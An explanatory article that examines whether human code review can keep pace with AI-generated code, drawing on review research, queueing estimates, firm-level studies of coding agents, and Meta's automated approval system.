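# Can People Still Review the Code That AI Writes?

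## What does a code reviewer check, and how much can one person review?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of the working software. The formal practice dates from 1976, when Fagan described IBM's inspections, which were planned meetings with preparation and follow-up. According to Monperrus's *The End of Code Review*, these inspections could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Over the following decades most teams dropped the meetings. One or two colleagues now read a small change on screen, when they have time, and write comments beside the lines.

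Until recently, a person had also written the code under review. AI systems now write much of the code at many software companies. Some complete lines as a person types, and others are coding agents, which plan, edit, run and submit code over many steps. Most of these companies still expect a person to review each change before they accept it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the number of changes per reviewer at one company about doubled as developers took up AI tools (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*). Whether human review can remain the check on this software depends partly on how well it worked before and how many hours it took.

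### One change, from writing to merge

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but has charged a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A developer finds the line that compares the total with 50 and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". She also writes a test, a short program that runs the delivery calculation on a £50 order and reports a failure unless the charge is zero. She adds it to the shop's test suite, the collection of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

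She then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. Some companies call it a diff. Colleagues see the old and new lines side by side, with her description of what she changed and why. They would see much the same thing if a coding agent had made the edit. A pull request is AI-authored if an AI system wrote most or all of its code, whoever submits it.

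When a programmer submits a change, a server automatically builds the program, runs the test suite and often applies static analysis, which inspects code for faults without running it. The tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so a person also reads the change. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in Gerrit, a review tool that several large open-source projects use. The programmer invites reviewers, Gerrit appoints them based on their experience with the files, or they volunteer. They comment, the programmer replies or uploads a new version, and they give the change a score. A project might require one positive score from a reviewer and one from the person or automatic tool that ran the tests. Once the change has both, Gerrit merges it into the main code.

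At the shop, the tests pass and the edited line looks right. But a reviewer who knows the code remembers that the invoice page calculates delivery separately, and that its comparison still reads "greater than". Nothing in the pull request points to that page. After a merge, the customer would see free delivery at the checkout and a delivery charge on the invoice. The pull request is a plausible but wrong patch, one that reads well and passes the tests but does not do what the shop required. Catching it takes careful review, in which a person reads the change closely enough to judge whether it does what it should and what else it affects.

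### What reviewers look for, and what they find

Programmers most often give finding bugs as their main reason for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers in 16 product teams, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects first, and 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning changes that don't affect correctness, such as making code more readable or consistent and removing dead code. Programmers also hoped that a reviewer might suggest a better design, though only 2% of managers mentioned this.

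Other purposes concern the team more than the code. All but one of the interviewees mentioned learning from reviews, and one manager valued reviews for training "backup developers" in areas that only one or two experts understood. Managers also wanted reviews to stop anyone from changing the software in secret. Monperrus draws a similar list of goals from Bacchelli and Bird and from a 2018 study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues: catching defects, enforcing conventions, passing on knowledge and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing.

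Approval also makes someone answerable for the change. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers want AI to flag risky changes, but not to merge code by itself or take final accountability. Monperrus wants coding agents to replace mandatory human review of routine changes, but he would keep a person's approval where someone must be legally responsible.

Researchers who counted review comments found that few concerned defects. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample of 570 comments from Microsoft reviews, 14% were about defects and 29% about code improvements. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only five were about security. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect and at least half were about maintainability.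 *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius) defines defects more broadly, to include code that works but is hard to understand or modify. In the nine industrial and 23 student reviews it covers, 75% of the defects found did not affect what the software visibly did.

The title of Czerwonka and colleagues' paper is stronger than their numbers support. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, from Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers detect. Suppose a change contains one bug, and the reviewer spots it and adds six remarks about naming. Only one comment in seven, about 14%, concerns a defect, yet the reviewer has caught every bug. The counts are better evidence of where reviewers put their effort. The interviews give some cause for concern about that, since one senior developer told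 Bacchelli and Bird about reviewers who had commented on formatting but missed security problems in the same change.

McIntosh and colleagues asked whether reviewed code had fewer defects after release. They studied four releases from three open-source systems (Qt, VTK and ITK) and computed each component's review coverage, the share of its pull requests with at least one recorded review by a person. Their regression models controlled for other known predictors of defects, such as a component's size and its earlier defects. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, but it added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases.

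The raw counts suggest why the link is weak. In Qt 5.0.0, people had reviewed every change in 87% of the components that turned out to have defects and in 90% of all components, so full coverage hardly distinguished good components from bad ones. The gap was wider in Qt 5.1.0, at 70% of defective components against 88% of all components, yet that is one of the two releases where coverage dropped out of the regression.

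What reviewers did with a change predicted defects more consistently than whether they had opened it. Among components with full coverage, those where people merged more changes without any discussion had more defects in all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test. A human approval with no written comment is called a silent approval. In both Qt releases, the models predicted at least two post-release defects in a typical component where more than 71% of changes were merged without discussion. The share of changes approved only by their own author was linked to defects in one release, and the share of hasty reviews in another. These results don't prove that discussion prevents defects because, as Monperrus points out, a disciplined team might both review thoroughly and write better code.

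### How fast a person can read code

McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty if the approval came faster than reading at 200 lines an hour would allow, a threshold they took from earlier research on student programmers. The better-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, ending in May 2006. Smart Bear, which sold them the review tool, analysed the records and summarised the results on the trade site CMCrossroads. It advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all.

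The measure behind this advice was defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* draws on the full account to explain how the company calculated it. The tool's defect records were unreliable, so the analysts picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. By this broad definition, the average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and reviewers found no defects in 61% of the reviews. Density was highest in reviews of under 200 lines. No review of more than 250 lines exceeded 37 defects per 1,000, according to a passage from the same account quoted in Brodzinski's *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*.

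Some of that decline is arithmetic, because defects found per line equal defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. Smart Bear also reported that reviewers found roughly the same number of defects per hour, about 15, whatever the size of the review. At that rate, a person who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and one who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The Cisco data are therefore decent evidence that finding defects takes time, but much weaker evidence that reviewers become less able to spot them after 400 lines. Large changes may also contain long stretches of renaming or other mechanical edits, with fewer defects to find.

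These figures also don't show what share of the faults reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many there were. If a review found nothing, the code may have been clean or the reviewer may have missed its faults. Some vendors nonetheless publish detection rates. Octopus Review, which sells automated review, claims in its post *AI Made Your PRs 33% Bigger. Reviews Got Worse* that detection falls from 87% of bugs in pull requests under 100 lines to 28% in those over 1,000, but gives no source for either number. QA Wolf, another vendor, describes the Cisco study and then says detection falls from 80–90% to below 50%. Conley also quotes an 87% from Smart Bear's account, but that figure is about defect density, which was below average in 87% of cases when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour.

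With those cautions, we can roughly estimate how much code one person can review in a week. Czerwonka and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes. At 200 to 500 lines an hour, that is 1,200 to 3,000 lines a week. The lower end is safer for unfamiliar code. Developers at Microsoft judged only 33% of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before. The share rose to about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part.

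### Review load

Lines are an awkward unit for planning, because ten lines of payment code can deserve more attention than 500 lines of renamed variables. Hours work better. Define a team's review load as

*load = (changes per week × hours of careful review per change) ÷ (reviewers × hours each can give per week)*

The numerator is the amount of reading the changes require, and the denominator is the amount the team can do. When the load is 1, the two are equal.

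Suppose, with invented figures, that a team produces 40 changes a week, each change takes one hour to review, and eight reviewers have six hours each. Review then takes 40 of the 48 available hours, a load of 0.83. If the number of changes doubles and each takes an hour and a half because it is larger or less familiar, the team needs 120 hours and still has 48, a load of 2.5. If reviewers keep to their standard, they can read 32 of the 80 changes, and the other 60% go without careful review. If they spread their time evenly, each change gets 36 minutes of the 90 it needs. To bring the load back to 0.83, the team would need 24 reviewers, or 18 hours a week from each of the eight. Neither is easy to get, and Houck cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, which is less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

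Trouble starts well before the load reaches 1, because changes do not arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to read on Monday cannot save the hour for Thursday, when four pull requests come in together. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with a single reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of widely varying length, the average wait before reading begins is

*wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)*

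For example, one of the eight reviewers gives six hours a week to changes that take an hour each on average. With three changes a week, the load is 0.5 and a change waits for one hour of reviewing time. With five a week, the original load of 0.83, it waits for five hours of reviewing time, which is most of a week. At 5.7 a week, the load is 0.95 and the wait is 19 hours of reviewing time, or more than three weeks, so a 14% rise in arrivals nearly quadruples the wait. Eight reviewers who could each take any change would do better at the same load, since one of them would often be free, but their waits would also climb steeply as the load approached 1. And for many changes, only one or two people know the code well enough to judge them.

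At loads above 1, the backlog grows every week. Careful review is then the binding limit, the constraint that caps the process, so relaxing any other constraint gains little. Faster coding only adds to the backlog unless the team reads less carefully or merges some changes unread.

### Too little time, and time that does not help

A reviewer may misjudge a change even with enough hours to review it, which the load formula doesn't account for. At the online shop, one reviewer might approve the delivery change after two minutes because nine other changes are waiting. She has reached the *time limit*, meaning she has too little time to read the code. Another might study the change for an hour and still approve it because she doesn't know that the invoice page does its own calculation. This is the *detection limit*, where a reviewer fails to see the fault even with time.

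Before AI wrote much code, there was already good evidence of a limit on what reviewers can detect. The difficulty that came up most clearly in Bacchelli and Bird's interviews was understanding the change, and the researchers could trace complaints about scheduling or lack of time back to it. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. One developer said that even after spending extra time on unfamiliar code, the understanding "isn't very deep". *What Is Code Review For?*, by the programmer Glyph, adds a cause that has little to do with experience. Reviewers can miss something in plain view because they are looking for something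 else, which is called inattentional blindness.

More reviewers, or more protected hours, ease the time limit. They do less for the detection limit unless the new reviewers know the surrounding code or the added hours are spent learning it. A shortage of time also makes detection worse, because a hurried reviewer is likely to skip steps such as running the program or asking the author in person what the change is for. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went to talk to someone in person in 20% to 40% of cases. The project's records may show only an approval without comments, whether the reviewer was rushed or didn't understand the change. To tell the two limits apart, researchers have to give reviewers ample time with a change that has a known fault and count how many find it.

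## Does AI-written code arrive faster than people can review it?

In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton looked for signs of overloaded reviewers at hundreds of software companies. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. They finished a new version on 14 November 2026, and Woodruff (2026) reports its main figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

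The data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They cover 445 million events involving 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. The events include pull requests, review comments, and activity in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks, called issues, and mark them as resolved when finished. Chen and Stratton can therefore compare how much code a firm produces with how much work it completes.

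### How the study isolates the effect of AI

A firm's output can grow for many reasons, so comparing the years before and after it adopted AI could overstate the tools' effect. Chen and Stratton use the fact that firms adopted coding agents at different times. In an invented example, one firm adopts agents in January and another in July. From January to June, pull requests rise by 40% at the first firm and by 10% at the second. The second firm had no agents yet, so its 10% is an estimate of how much pull requests would have risen at the first firm without them. The other 30 percentage points are the estimated effect of the agents. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, as TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains.

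The method works only if the two firms would have grown at the same rate without agents. That assumption fails if the first firm adopted agents because it was about to build a large new product, since it would have written more code anyway. Comparisons also get harder towards the end of the period, because few firms without agents were left. By March 2026, 95% of the firms had adopted coding agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

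### More code and longer waits

Press reports in October described an earlier edition of the paper, with data to March 2026. The estimates have grown since then.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Time from submission to merge | +49% | – |
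| Time from submission to approval | – | +56.1% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The last row matters most. According to several headlines in October, agents produce more code but no more software. That claim is too strong given the newest edition's results, although Chen and Stratton call the 13.7% borderline. Earlier assistants, which only complete lines, still had close to zero effect on resolved issues. The five additional months of data may have captured better agents, or firms that had learned to use them. The sample also changed, from more than 700 firms to 655, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

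The two measures of time have different end points, so the difference between 49% and 56.1% is not necessarily an increase. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, citing the earlier edition, reported that the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

The November edition also splits the time to approval into the wait before a reviewer starts, which is 59.9% longer, and the review itself, which is 58.5% longer. Reviewers also wrote more comments, and in the October edition the share of pull requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled. So reviewers don't seem to have responded to the load by approving changes unread, which should have made reviews shorter.

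Changes that reviewers send back add to the load because someone has to review them again. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how speeding up one task can slow a whole workflow. It describes a software team whose review queues lengthen as people discover more defects downstream. Suppose reviewers used to return 20 of every 100 pull requests and now return 40, each of them once. Every 100 pull requests then need 140 reviews instead of 120. With 23% more pull requests as well, total reviews rise by over 40%.

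In the simple queue model of the previous section, a rise in load from 0.83 to 0.89 is enough to make the wait 60% longer, even if the average review takes no more time. A 60% longer wait therefore doesn't mean that firms have 60% too few reviewers.

### Who does the extra reviewing

Firms moved people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. For a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and six reviewing, that would mean about 15.5 hours of coding and 8.6 of review. According to UA.News, the October edition reported that the share of employees who review code rose by 14%, with no significant change in total employment.

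Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to AI by rubber-stamping. After reading the paper, he withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder". That slightly overstates the estimates. Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers at these firms put about as much labour into each line as before, on average. Keeping up that effort made reviews take longer, though the longer times probably include days when a reviewer was waiting for the author to reply or working on another change.

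In the data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people in a firm understand each part of its software, and that hiring does little to raise it quickly. This fits the Microsoft finding on reviewers who were new to the code. But the 82.8% reflects how firms assign reviews and doesn't measure how well newcomers would do if firms gave them time to learn.

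Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was slightly negative. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults. They may be, since they sent more changes back to their authors. But bug reports would also stay flat if AI-written code were no worse than other code, or if its faults took longer to surface. A count of Jira reports is also weak evidence about serious failures. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, though one of the 21 engineers they interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

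*Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, also from Jellyfish, is weak evidence against longer review times. The benchmark covers more than 700 companies from November 2025 to January 2026 and finds that pull requests were rising while cycle times were falling. But cycle time usually includes writing a change as well as reviewing it. If writing a change drops from six days to two and reviewing it grows from seven days to ten, the total falls from 13 days to 12 even though review is slower. The benchmark also follows a general trend over 13 weeks, without comparing firms that had adopted agents with firms that had not, and Jellyfish has a commercial interest in showing its customers that AI tools are worthwhile.

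### From lines of code to releases

After a team marks an issue as resolved, the change may still take months to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) track work through to releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers publish. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers.

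Unlike Chen and Stratton, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. A developer from the same year would have been a poor match because so many people were using AI tools privately. They also accounted for activity over the previous 12 weeks, since people often try a new tool just as they start a busy period. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

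The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer in real time, and autonomous agents that take a task away and return with a pull request. News reports gave different figures because they covered different generations. Quartz (2026) reported 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, which are the effects of agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported up to 180% more activity and 30% more releases, which are the combined effects of all three generations. "Activity" means commits, the small sets of changes that a developer saves while working. Both sets of figures are in the edition of 27 May 2026.

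| Increase in | Agents working alongside a developer | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Pull requests | 65% | about 150% |
| Releases | 20% | 30% |

The figures for lines of code are hard to interpret. An agent can generate thousands of lines for a new hobby project that nobody reviews, and the percentages were larger for developers who had previously been less active. The 65% rise in pull requests is a better guide to what reached reviewers, although many public projects have only one developer and no reviewer.

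Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose that human effort stays fixed and the earlier stage starts to produce *A* times as much. The later stage then produces *G* times as much, where

*G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), and ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

Here θ is the percentage by which the later stage's output rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily extra code can replace human effort. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of people, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

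Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and programmers submit twice as much code, *G* is 1.21, so the later stage produces 21% more. If they submit ten times as much, it produces 26% more, and code beyond that adds almost nothing. Only more human effort, or AI that can also do the later stage's work, can raise output noticeably further.

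But Demirer and colleagues chose the low value of σ to fit the observed pattern, in which gains shrink from stage to stage, so it is not independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. Suppose a project releases a new version every three months, however much code its developers write. The number of releases would not rise, and in the model the explanation would be scarce human effort. The formula also holds effort fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied did move labour into review.

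### Inside Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among changes that people merged, the lines of code per change rose by 105.9% over one year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and coding agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code as a year before, and a reviewer reading at the same speed would need about three times as long to read it. A paper by He and colleagues describes similar pressure at a company that set its developers a target of doubling their output.

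At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year. Adams and colleagues don't say how large the fall was, but they mention that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Meta's remedy is a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a human reviewer. It first sorts changes by whether a person or a program wrote them and excludes certain kinds, such as changes to financial systems subject to audit rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident in the live service. Among AI-written changes from sources with a good safety record, the half it rates safer can go forward. Next, a language model reads the code. It can approve a change only if every part falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. Changes that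 fail any step go to a person.

RADAR had assessed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them by the time of the paper. The changes it merged were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also say RADAR cut the median time to complete a change by more than 330%. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes with human review took more than four times as long.

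RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, which may help explain its low incident rate. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even before review. To measure what human review would have added, Meta could send a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the faults they find.

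The other remedy makes developers review the work of their own agents. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, responds to the same complaint, that agents produce more code than peer reviewers can absorb. Its system infers what the developer wanted from their conversation with the agent. It then summarises what the code does, without looking at the conversation, and scores the difference between the two. It also points out the parts of the change that most need a person's attention. On 118 changes, its scores agreed closely with those that people gave.

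Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because defects can take months to appear. Self-review saves the colleague's time, but it also means that nobody else checks the change. At the online shop in the previous section, the developer who forgot about the invoice page would have forgotten it again when she reviewed her own change.

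### Figures from companies that sell analytics

The most quoted figures on review load come from vendors. Faros AI sells software that measures engineering teams, so it gains when managers believe that AI has created a problem they need to measure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) uses Faros's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams to argue for tighter specifications. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. These teams also completed 21% more tasks and had 9% more bugs. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitClear, another analytics vendor, found about four times as much code for about 12% more delivered value. GitClear concedes that some of the 12% reflects stronger developers choosing to use AI. The same objection applies to Faros's data, because teams that adopt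 AI early may differ from others in many ways. These results point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's, but their sizes deserve less trust.

### Could something other than review explain the gap?

Even if reviewers had time to spare, the amount of code would grow faster than the amount of finished software, because writing code is only part of the work. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate from the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code take up 25% to 35% of the work. The rest includes deciding what to build, designing it, reviewing it and getting it to customers.

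The firms Chen and Stratton studied produced 44% more code with 22.7% less coding labour, or about 86% more code per hour of coding. If coding is 30% of the work, the labour per feature falls from 1 to 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 1.86 = 0.86, so the same staff could finish about 16% more features. Bain's range of 25% to 35% for coding's share of the work gives an increase of 13% to 19%. Chen and Stratton estimate that resolved issues rose by 13.7%. The calculation is rough and assumes that a feature needs as many lines of code as before, but it suggests that faster coding alone would produce about this modest a rise in finished work, even with no shortage of reviewers.

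The longer waits are therefore better evidence of a review bottleneck than the gap between code and releases. They also help distinguish a review bottleneck from other explanations, such as slow product decisions. In a post about an early version of the Harvard study, Jellyfish lists requirements, design and coordination between teams among the things that may delay delivery. If a firm were slow to decide what to build, its programmers would submit fewer changes, and reviewers should get to them sooner. Chen and Stratton instead found more changes and slower reviews.

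*Weak demand* ought to have the same effect, and there is some evidence of it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people download software. New apps had multiplied on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, with a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't go up in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't be used to determine which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

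Demand could still lengthen the average wait, because when code is easy to write, developers submit changes that they would not have bothered to write before, and reviewers may sensibly leave those until last. The average would then rise without delaying anything that customers want. Jellyfish notes that many companies give AI low-risk maintenance work rather than important features. To rule this explanation out, researchers would need to compare waits for changes of equal importance. The October edition found no change in the size or complexity of tasks, but this is only weak evidence against it, since a small task can be urgent or trivial.

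*Integration*, the work of combining changes and getting them to pass automatic tests, is harder to separate from review. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code. Teams ran its automatic checks 59% more often, but the median team's activity on the main code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Delays between approval and release can't explain Chen and Stratton's newest figures, which measure time only up to approval. Failed tests could explain part of those figures, because many reviewers won't start on a change until it passes, but they wouldn't explain why reviewers write more comments or send more changes back.

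Finally, finished work may lag behind code. Jellyfish raised this possibility when the early version showed no increase in features, and the 13.7% increase in the November edition fits that explanation. But a review bottleneck could be one cause of the lag, since work is finished later when it has to wait for review. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that a senior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the bottleneck moves elsewhere when coding speeds up. At many of these firms it seems to have moved to review, though probably not at all of them or for every kind of change.

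### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. In their model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Over the five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year, respectively.

Both numbers come from a model in which review limits output, so they can't confirm that it does. They also assume that firms will have uses for more than four times as much software, which the app stores give some reason to doubt. They are still worth taking seriously as an estimate of the incentive to speed up review, even if the true gain is a fraction of that size. Woodruff points out that a firm can respond by making changes smaller and tests better, so that a person understands each change sooner, or by letting more changes through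 automatically and setting managers a target for time to merge. The time to approval falls in both cases, so a firm that tracks only that number won't know which it has done.

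## What happens to human review when the load grows?

A study by He and colleagues followed one company to see whether people kept reviewing code changes as the number of changes grew. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed its several hundred engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of AI use, but took no part in the analysis.

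The developers reached the target in the tenth month. They averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. AI probably doesn't account for all of that increase. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use had changed with colleagues whose use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, and stricter methods gave smaller effects. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored changes, though the researchers couldn't observe how the company applied it.

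### Where the extra changes went

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. If the time to review each change and each reviewer's hours had stayed the same, the review load would have doubled too. A team that started at a comfortable load of 0.83 would have ended near 1.7, with a backlog that grew every week.

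People stopped reviewing many of the changes, so the backlog didn't grow like that. Human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%. Automated coverage rose from about 19% to 84% and overtook human coverage soon after the email. If both final percentages are for the same pull requests, at most 16% had no review, and between 16% and 32% had only automated review.

Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of pull requests with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with silent approvals stayed at roughly half. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the counts changed very differently from the shares. The approximate counts below are for every 100 pull requests at the start.

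| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

So reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. This calculation assumes that the percentages and the 3.1 start from the same months, which may not be quite right. In a separate series of only merged pull requests, the share with a human comment had peaked at about 48% before the email. Starting from that peak, the number of changes with a human comment would have grown by a factor of only 1.4.

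Another of He and colleagues' measures lends some support to the table. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The table implies similar changes per person after adjusting for the 1.5-fold increase in reviewers, with about 1.1 times as many commented reviews and 1.9 times as many silent approvals.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. At 200 lines an hour, a 35-line change takes about ten minutes to read, and the reviewer may have nothing to add. Silent approvals were also the most common outcome before the load grew. But comments hardly rose while reviews doubled. If reviewers had kept reading as closely, and each change had needed as many remarks as before, comments should have doubled too. Automated reviewers may have pointed out some problems first, leaving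 people less to say. Or reviewers may have had only enough attention to read about as many changes closely as before, and approved the rest after a lighter look. That would matter because McIntosh and colleagues linked merging without discussion to more defects after release.

He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were just as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Late in the period, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which explains part of the drop in coverage. It is unclear how large that part is, or whether anyone chose to leave the other changes unread because they were safe. The researchers had no second company to compare with, so they describe the decline in coverage without estimating how much of it AI caused.

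### What merge and revert rates miss

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting bad code through. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others.

The merge rate is nearly useless as a sign of quality here because it depends on how strict the reviewers are, and their strictness may have changed. A company that approved every change without reading it would have a very high merge rate.

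Reverts come later, so they are better evidence, but a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the whole change. In the online shop example, the developer corrects the free-delivery rule at the checkout but not on the invoice page. A customer complains three weeks later, and another programmer corrects the invoice page. Nobody reverts the original change, because the checkout now works, so the fault doesn't show up in the revert rate even though it reached customers. Reverts are even less likely to reveal security holes, because a program can run normally for years with one. Code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted.

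Rising volume also lowers the revert rate, even when the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and all their pull requests by 1.8. A developer who used to submit 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now submit 180, about three of them reverts. The rate falls from 2% to about 1.6%, although there are more failed changes to clean up.

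In the same estimates, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to fix old bugs that nobody had found time for, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's issue records. They also sorted pull requests mostly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so part of the increase may be an effect of the sorting.

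They did try a more direct test, checking how often a pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This was 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored pull requests than after others. But new features from the same author were also 4.8 points more common, and the difference between the two effects was close to zero. This suggests busier developers more than worse code, which is mildly reassuring, but the test is crude. About 46% of all pull requests were followed by such a fix within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The invoice repair would not have counted, because a different programmer made it more than two weeks later.

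He and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out some loss of quality. That seems right, because the results would look much the same if quality had held up or if it had declined slowly in ways that take months to show.

### Slower where people still comment

Review at this company also got slower. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The wait for review to begin was about 15% longer. AI-authored pull requests also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. It could also mean that AI-written changes are harder to follow in ways that line counts don't capture, so reviewers ask more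 questions without requesting more changes.

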